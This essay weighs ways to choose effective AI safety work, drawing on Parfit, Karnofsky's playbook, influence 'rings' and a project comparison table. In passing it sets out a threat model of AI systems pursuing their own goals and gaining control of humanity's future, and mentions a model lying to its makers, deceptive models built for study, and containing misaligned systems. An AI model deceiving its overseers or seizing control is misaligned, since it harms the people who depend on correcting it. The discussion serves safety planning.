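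Parfit concludes that people should consider what they do together with others as well as what each does alone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable. Parfit's conclusion also applies to harm. In another of his examples, a thousand torturers each make a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause severe pain. Each torturer could say that their own contribution made no perceptible difference, and someone whose work speeds up a race between AI companies by an hour might make the same excuse.

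Unlike thirst, humanity's survival is all or nothing, so a small contribution to it has to decide the outcome in at least one possible future, specified in detail. But the things that protect humanity, such as a company's habits, can improve in steps too small to notice.

Older methods of analyzing accidents trace a failure through a chain of events to a root cause. This leaves out feedback loops and background conditions, such as whether staff take safety seriously, what safety features cost and how strong the competitive pressure is. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore think it simplistic to require all safety work to show that it reduces risk directly. For example, a tool that detects unusual behavior in an AI system might help indirectly by reducing alarm fatigue, in which operators start ignoring warnings because they hear so many.

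Tracing a single chain of events can miss most of an action's benefit. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if five safeguards all fail, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing. The risk is 3.1%. If a better safety culture cuts every safeguard's chance of failing to 45%, the risk falls to 1.8%. Someone who considered the effect on only one safeguard would estimate that the risk falls only to 2.8%.

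### When someone else would have been enough

Sometimes several people each do enough on their own to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose two teams find the same flaw in Magma's system, and either team's report would have stopped the release. Neither team made a decisive difference, because the other's report would have been enough.

Parfit discusses a harmful version of this, in which two people shoot a third and either shot alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to say that neither did wrong because neither made a difference. He argues that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together help or harm people. Philosophers dispute how far this principle extends. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), one critic, Eggleston, thinks the principle commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally.

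But Parfit doesn't tell people to join every successful group, and in one of his examples, asking for a difference gives the right answer. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are already going to do it. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth person's equal share of the rescue would be twenty lives, but joining would save nobody extra, so they should save the ten.

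The case of the two teams is different, provided that neither can count on the other. If each has an independent 80% chance of finding the flaw, one team alone leaves a 20% chance that nobody finds it. Adding a second team cuts this to 4%. The second team's work will probably turn out to be unnecessary, but it still has a good difference-making story, in which the first team misses the flaw.

### Telling a group's story

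A planner can handle many of these cases by telling a story about a whole group. For example, a thousand letters persuade the senator, who casts the deciding vote for a law that stops Magma. Such a story can be as concrete as one about a single person. The planner then asks how much the group's chance of success would fall if she didn't take part. In the letter campaign, it would fall by 0.1 percentage points.

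The mildest version of the test already allows actions that aren't decisive on their own. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* accepts talking to friends and family about extinction, because they are part of the public and politicians pay some attention to the public. The post also mentions BlueDot Impact, which plans to put thousands of people a year through courses on AI risk so that many small effects add up.

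A story in which a group succeeds still depends on its members turning up. In another of Parfit's rescues, a hundred people will die unless all four possible rescuers come, and one of the four could save fifty other people instead. Joining is clearly better if the other three are certain to come. If each of them has an independent 80% chance of coming, joining saves about 51 people on average, compared with 50 for the alternative, and if the chance is 70%, it saves about 34.

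If all four come, each makes a difference of 100 lives, although together they save only 100. Parfit sees no objection to this. Hoffman, in *Against responsibility*, complains of "massive double-counting" when people hold each individual responsible for everything that happens. The two views are compatible. Each rescuer needs to know that 100 lives depend on whether they come, but a donor who added up the four rescuers' effects would think the rescue had saved 400 people.

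Judging each act separately can also leave a group stuck with a worse option. Suppose two safety organizations both back a weak standard. A strong one would be better, but companies would ignore both standards if the organizations disagreed, so neither organization has a good story for how switching alone would help. On Parfit's view, they should ask what they could achieve together, and one should try to persuade the other.

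Vendrov's procedure starts from a decisive action, but he thinks indirect help matters more overall. For any story in which someone does something decisive, he can write others in which the planner assists that person, studies the likely consequences or offers a word of encouragement. Each of these stories is unlikely to come true, but he thinks that together they account for most of a person's expected impact. He gives no estimate to support this. The claim seems plausible for a manager who can help dozens of projects, but less so for someone with a rare skill that one project badly needs.

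Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that wanting to make a difference yourself can conflict with wanting the world to be better, particularly in people who dislike risk. For example, suppose a hundred people can each either save one life for certain or take one of a hundred tickets, exactly one of which will save 200 lives. People who want to be confident of making a difference will save the one life. If everyone does so, they save 100 people instead of the 200 they would have saved by all taking tickets.

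The test allows people to take a ticket, because a story in which the ticket wins passes. It does little harm to shared work when people use it only to prompt thought. But if they use it as a filter and insist on a moment when their own work decides the outcome, they would reject the letters and most work on safety culture. Accepting stories about what a group achieves avoids much of this problem, but it weakens the filter, since almost anyone can claim to belong to some worthwhile effort.

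### Why the simplest stories involve power

Vendrov noticed that many of the most promising stories amounted to "acquire power, then use it for good". One person has very little influence compared with the rest of the world, so the simplest way to write a story in which that person clearly changes history is to make them powerful first. Power is also useful for almost any goal.

A story can hide how unlikely one of its steps is. If a researcher persuades a hundred colleagues to change Magma's culture, the writer has to explain why a hundred people changed their minds. If the researcher becomes Magma's chief executive and cancels the release, the writer has to explain only one decision. The second story is easier to tell, but only because the writer can cover the very unlikely step of getting the job in a few words.

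Hoffman makes a broader argument about the effective altruism movement. People who feel responsible for everything try to control everything, so they plan to gain control first and do good with it afterwards. But control is useful for many goals, so they have to compete with people who want it for other reasons, using much the same methods. They hide information that others might misuse, tell simplified stories to get people to act, and lose the trust of people who might have cooperated with them. Hoffman expects them never to reach the stage of doing good, so their methods will affect the world far more than their intentions.

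The story of SafeOrg, the cautious company that overtakes Magma, shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose the founders of three companies each tell that story about their own company. At most one company can lead, and each has to speed up to stay ahead of the others. Outsiders also can't easily tell which founders are really cautious because, as Hoffman points out, anyone can claim to seek power for the greater good.

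Hoffman says that plans to take control of everything have always failed, but the essay doesn't examine enough cases to establish this. The argument is also weaker against more limited plans. Someone who runs for office to pass a particular law is seeking power too, but voters can see what the power is for and can take it away.

Vendrov would rather people looked for ways to cooperate, for instance by improving collaboration between the leading AI companies. The reader who expected commercial pressure to drive companies ever faster replied that this may be wishful thinking. In that reader's view, an organization free of that pressure would need to get well ahead of the others and act largely alone, so seeking power is a sad but necessary decision.

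This objection shows that cooperative stories can have missing steps too. Someone who relies on an agreement between companies has to explain why the companies would keep it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a leading company can hold back for a few weeks without anyone taking it over, but they are not evidence that several rivals would hold back together for years.

### Does anyone have to perform a pivotal act?

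People disagree in a similar way about pivotal acts, single acts that would end the danger from AI. In an online debate, one critic wanted people to stop using the term because it encourages them to think up heroic schemes, such as tiny robots that destroy the chips AI runs on. Such schemes are easier to think about than the real, messy problem, but the critic thought they were probably harder to carry out than solving it.

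The critic compared AI safety to running a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by improving many parts of it and adding layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. The critic accepted that a drastic act could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, such as an armed team storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But most of a plant's safety comes from ordinary measures.

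A defender of the term replied that these were general points about complex systems, and that AGI is a new kind of event. The defender expected it to kill everyone unless people used some new technology to stop dangerous AI from spreading. On this view, a pivotal act looks harder than other plans partly because people describe it concretely. People can stay hopeful about a vague plan because they never have to work out how it ends.

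The critic thought the world could turn away from catastrophe gradually, without any event that seemed important at the time. For instance, companies would have a reason to build aligned AI if it also worked better, although the critic didn't claim this would be enough. Another participant worried that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't end the danger even if people carried out all of them. The critic agreed that people should ask what safe ending a plan leads to, but disagreed that small changes generally fail to add up.

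The letter campaign helps explain what they disagree about. Small contributions are valuable if together they might add up to what humanity needs, but they achieve nothing if they certainly can't, as when a thousand people write to a senator who needs more than five thousand letters. Nobody knows how much humanity needs, so it would be rash to dismiss small contributions. But someone making one should still be able to say what larger effort it belongs to and how that effort could be enough.

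### Drastic acts and unnoticed chances

Someone who wrongly believes that only a drastic act can save humanity may do great damage, whereas wrongly trusting in letters may only waste an afternoon. Several people gave this warning in reply to Ladish's advice to play to one's outs. One commenter pointed out that a terrible plan can look rational to someone who assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that there is no other way to survive.

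The commenter added that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem. So advice that helps nearly everyone could still do more harm than good. If a destructive plan does 20 times as much harm as a good plan does good, five readers with destructive plans would outweigh 95 with good ones.

Ladish thought this concern was legitimate, but suggested that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

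Asking for a survival story doesn't in itself favor drastic plans, because cooperative plans have stories too. When used to prompt thought, it may even discourage drastic plans, since anyone who writes out a plan to take control has to consider who would resist. When used as a filter, it becomes biased if people prefer the stories that are easiest to tell. The danger is greatest when people treat a story as permission to act. They may then feel justified in a drastic act because it saves humanity in one imagined future, even if it would cause doom in many others.

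## How does one choose between actions that all have a story?

Talking to friends and family about extinction passes the test in *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, but the post also raises the question of whether contacting a local representative or building an audience online would do more good. A story that describes only one of these options isn't enough to choose between them.

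In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), experts imagine a world that the AI safety community saved from catastrophe and say what the community did. Separately, they say which activity would reduce the risk most, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. An expert might answer that a treaty saved the imagined world but still recommend technical research, because they see little chance of getting the treaty.

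### Distance from the decision

The post on specific stories had a planned sequel about ranking actions, and its author sketched the main idea in a comment. The idea uses an archery target with the decision in the middle. For a treaty between the United States and China that bans superintelligence, the bullseye is being Donald Trump or Xi Jinping. Their closest advisers are in the next ring, and the policy writers those advisers read are in the one after. Each ring has perhaps 5 to 10 times less impact than the one inside it.

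That range makes a great difference over several rings. If an ordinary voter is five rings from the leader, the voter has about 3,000 times less impact at a factor of 5 per ring, and 100,000 times less at a factor of 10. The target can therefore show that two actions differ enormously in impact, but it can't show which is better when they are close.

It also leaves out the chance of reaching a ring. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of becoming a policy writer whom advisers read. If an adviser has ten times as much impact as that writer, trying to become an adviser is the better plan only if it has more than a 5% chance of success. Stories about gaining power also tend to leave out the chance of success.

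Large differences between rings are plausible because the sources of a person's influence multiply. A policy writer needs access, a good argument and the reader's trust, and one with twice as much of each may have eight times the effect. But *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* denies that some individuals are orders of magnitude more important than everyone else for making the world better, and argues that too much focus on securing high-impact opportunities is unhelpful to the collective effort. Both views could be partly right. A president has far more power over a treaty than a voter does, but still needs voters, officials and negotiators to get a treaty agreed.

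The bullseye may also contain more than one person. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues for targeting roughly 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will there is, rather than concentrating on Trump. If that is right, a planner who can't reach the president could still reach someone who matters. A similar diagram in *Nuanced Models for the Influence of Information* places people around a decision by their relative influence, and could use color to show where each of them stands on the issue. The color would be useful because a planner gains little by persuading an adviser who already agrees.

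### Many weak attempts

A planner who can't get closer to the middle can make more attempts. The comment gives BlueDot Impact's courses as an example. Suppose they reach 3,000 civil servants, each four rings from the leader. If impact falls by a factor of 5 with each ring, their combined impact is almost five times the leader's, but if it falls by a factor of 10, their combined impact is less than a third of the leader's. The result depends more on this factor, which nobody has measured, than on the number of students.

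Adding people helps less if the outer rings are already crowded. Ten policy writers can keep an adviser well informed, but the adviser can't read a hundred times as much if there are a thousand of them.

*Bricks and exponentials* raises a different doubt about volume. It asks how to value a successful video by Palisade, an AI safety organization. If the video helps start a process in which exponentially more people change their minds over three years, it may be the best thing Palisade has ever done. But suppose somebody sets up a program to produce more videos like it. Ten times as many would still be too few to matter, and a thousand times as many would make the original video almost irrelevant. This argument is too strict if videos work like letters to a senator who might need any number of them, since each one then adds a little. It is still a fair warning to anyone who expects volume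 to be enough without knowing how much it would take.

### Three projects compared

The target shows how much influence an action has, but influence can be useless in some worlds and harmful in others. Suppose a research group has time for one of three projects.

The demonstration project has the most vivid story. On the evening before a release, the group shows Magma's chief executive a model lying to its makers, and she cancels the release. This works only if the decision rests with one person who is still undecided, which is unusual.

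In the next most vivid story, Magma fixes a dangerous system in time by using a training technique that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably. But reliable systems are also more useful, so companies in a race would use the technique to deploy stronger systems sooner. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities in this way.

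Security work is the dullest option. It means replacing old login systems and limiting who can copy a model, which makes theft a little harder in every scenario.

The table gives invented effects on the chance of survival, in percentage points. The bottom row combines them using the formula for an action's value.

| World | Probability | Demonstration | Technique | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
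| Alignment is easy | 30% | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Alignment is hard; companies are careful | 20% | 0 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Alignment is hard; companies race | 45% | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Alignment is hard; one undecided executive decides | 5% | +2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| All worlds | 100% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.26 |

The security work, the dullest of the projects, comes out best, and the technique does more harm than good. The demonstration would have to raise the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points, instead of 2, in the one world where it helps to match the security work.

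The technique's ranking depends heavily on how likely companies are to be careful. If that probability rises from 20% to 22%, and the probability of the racing world falls to match, the technique stops being harmful overall. At 25% it is worth as much as the demonstration, and at 31% as much as the security work, whose total hardly changes. A group that doesn't trust its probabilities to within ten points has a good reason to prefer the security work. The group could also develop the technique and keep it private until it knows how companies are behaving. If it could do this perfectly, the technique would be worth +0.40, the most of the three, but the secret could leak and companies could change their behavior.

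The numbers in such a table should estimate what one more project adds, which is easy to get wrong. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divided a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected because they thought 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance and 500 would have had 8%, the average researcher adds 0.01 percentage points, but each of the last 500 adds only 0.004.

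### Breaking a story of failure

The group could also start from how things go wrong, as in the earlier bomb example. That example covered only the end of the story, when flying fragments hit people standing nearby. Before that, a timer reaches zero and activates a diode, which lets current flow from the battery into the explosive. Stopping the timer or cutting the circuit would therefore also prevent the injuries.

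The post with the bomb example applies the same method to AGI. It starts from Richard Ngo's argument, which has four steps: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will differ from what people want, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. The post focuses on the two steps about goals, which it judges that more work could most easily make false. It derives six research questions from them and matches each with proposals that existed at the time.

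| Why the danger arises | What researchers could look for | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the pursuit of goals | Training that doesn't | Training a system to care only about the immediate result |
| Goals help with many tasks | Useful tasks that need no goals | A system that only predicts data, or only does science |
| Goals grow in scope | A way to keep them narrow | Penalties for having a large effect on the world |
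| Complex human values are hard to instill | An easier way to instill them | Learning values from people |
| Small errors in a goal are dangerous | A system that is safe despite errors | A system that lets people correct it |
| Simple goals don't match human values | A simple goal that is safe anyway | Imitating humans |

Proposals are easier to compare when they all have to break the same catastrophe story, because separate survival stories would give each proposal a future designed to suit it. For example, training AI systems to win debates might break the story in two places, since winning a debate could be a simple goal that is safe, and it could also stay narrow.

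The comparison can mislead if the story of failure is wrong. The post gives the example of someone who fears a ghost in the machine that rewrites its own code to remove its constraints. They might work hard on stopping AI systems from editing their code, which would address their fear but probably not the real danger. A planner can also choose the wrong steps to examine. The 2020 post passed over strategies for preventing AGI from being built because it considered them "incredibly unlikely to succeed". Barnett and Scher's preferred future depends on a halt, which a planner who had ruled out that step would never have considered.

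Breaking a story also helps much less when many others remain. Suppose each way for AI to cause doom independently has a 50% chance of happening. With two such ways, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. With five, removing one raises it only from 3% to 6%. A survival story has to explain how we avoid all five, so it is better at exposing the dangers that a project leaves in place, but worse at finding alternatives because the planner has already chosen a route.

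### One project or several?

One reader of the bomb post thought disaster was the more likely default and so put more weight on survival stories, but wanted people to divide their effort between the two approaches in proportion to their beliefs. The post's writer disagreed, arguing that someone who is 80% confident that disaster is the default should probably work entirely on that assumption. Similarly, someone guessing a series of random digits, 80% of them ones, should guess "one" every time, which gets 80% right. Guessing "one" only 80% of the time gets 68% right.

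The reader replied that research has diminishing returns, which guesses don't. Suppose the first hour on a project is worth as much as the next two, and those are worth as much as the next four, so that value grows roughly with the logarithm of the hours. If one project has an 80% chance of being the important one and another has 20%, and x is the share of time that goes to the likelier project, the expected value depends on

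0.8 × log(x) + 0.2 × log(1 − x)

This is highest when 0.8/x = 0.2/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8, so the best split of time matches the probabilities. The writer accepted part of this, and expected to spend about 80% of their time on the favorite in the long run, because they would learn things that made them switch.

Under the same formula, one person in a large field should usually work on a single project. Suppose 950 researchers work on the more likely project and 50 on the other. One more person adds 0.8/950 to the more likely project and 0.2/50 to the other, almost five times as much. The newcomer should work only on the project that is probably less important, as long as returns diminish like this and other researchers don't correct the imbalance first.

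### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in 2023 for approaching AI safety with a playbook rather than a single plan. A playbook is a set of actions that might each help, so people can try several and do more of what works. A plan suits situations like starting a company, where people fail by default and have to get several unusual things right. He thought a playbook suited AI better because humanity had a real chance of avoiding disaster even if the safety field hardly grew.

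His favorite plays, of which he described four, help a little if they go fairly well, help a lot if they go very well, and don't depend on the other plays.

| Play | Modest success | Great success | A main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Somewhat more accurate feedback in training, or one convincing case of a model hiding its misbehavior | A cheap technique that works even on systems far beyond human ability | AI may pass human level too quickly for the work to help |
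| Standards and monitoring | Several companies adopt a loose, voluntary standard, and refusing starts to look odd | Governments copy it into law and the United States enforces it abroad | Careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them |
| A careful AI company | It pays for safety work and shows rivals better practices | It gains a lead of several months and uses AI to do alignment research | Its leaders can always argue that they must race now to do good later |
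| Information security | Stealing a powerful system takes months | An environment secure enough to hold a misaligned system, which he calls far-fetched | States may be able to steal anything |

Karnofsky called the careful company the play with the most potential for harm, but he also thinks it is often worthwhile. Readers may want to discount that second view because his wife, as he disclosed, is president of Anthropic and owns a large stake in it.

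The playbook's advantage is that it helps even if only some of its efforts work. Suppose four efforts each have an independent 50% chance of working. If a plan needs all four to work, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding, so it can't reduce the risk of doom by more than about 6 points on average. If each effort that works reduces the risk by 5 points regardless of the others, the four together reduce it by 10 points on average. A survival story can make it seem that all four have to work when each would help by itself.

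Safety standards might not prevent catastrophe if only some AI companies follow them. Carl Shulman, one of the people whose ideas Karnofsky drew on, compared AI standards with campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which cut the use of both by more than half. He argued that AI is different because the effective computing power behind it grows at least fourfold each year, so a company that ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of the resources can create the same danger within two years. Rules that bind nearly everybody may therefore only buy time, though Shulman thought that even 3, 6 or 12 extra months could be enough to make alignment work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky is more hopeful about partial adoption, because the side with 90% of the resources usually wins and responsible companies could use their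 AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones. They disagree about whether safety requires that nobody build dangerous systems or only that safe systems outnumber them.

The standards play has since had a mixed record. Karnofsky explained in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world* that he liked standards partly because they seemed useful whichever AI risk a person feared. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls helping METR develop the idea of company policies that call it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until specified protections are in place. He hoped such policies would force companies to work urgently on the protections. He later led the revision in which Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down on its own, less responsible companies would take the lead, a worry Karnofsky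 had listed in 2023. It also said that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that would trigger burdensome measures. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

Under a playbook approach, one drops a play that isn't working. But the playbook had no advance criteria for failure, and no replacement for a standard that gives way under competition. With a survival story in which Anthropic stops because of its pledge, people could have seen that step fail. Writing a story would also reveal conflicts between plays. For example, a careful company that races to stay ahead makes it harder for everyone to slow down.

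### Choosing when the estimates are poor

By 2025 Karnofsky had a list of 39 projects he wanted to see, from training deceptive models for study to preventing anyone from planting secret loyalties in AI systems. He advises picking several that seem competitive, then choosing among them by personal fit and energy for the work. This makes sense when estimates of impact are rough. If one project looks twice as valuable as another, but that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, someone who would be three times as productive on the second should probably choose it.

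Fit can't make up for a gap of two rings on the target, which would be a factor of 25 to 100. Fit is also hard to judge honestly, as Bailey found when a promise to give away the extra pay made a job much less appealing.

Even people well suited to their work may not do more good than harm. Karnofsky thinks a person's work in AI safety has worse than 51-to-49 odds of doing so, because people overestimate how reliably good their actions are. He finds 60 to 40 more reasonable for efforts with a smaller scope. If the possible good and harm are equally large, a project with 60-to-40 odds is worth as much on average as one ten times its size with 51-to-49 odds. He still works on AI because the stakes are so large, but suggests that people who want a small, dependable benefit consider farm animal welfare or global poverty.
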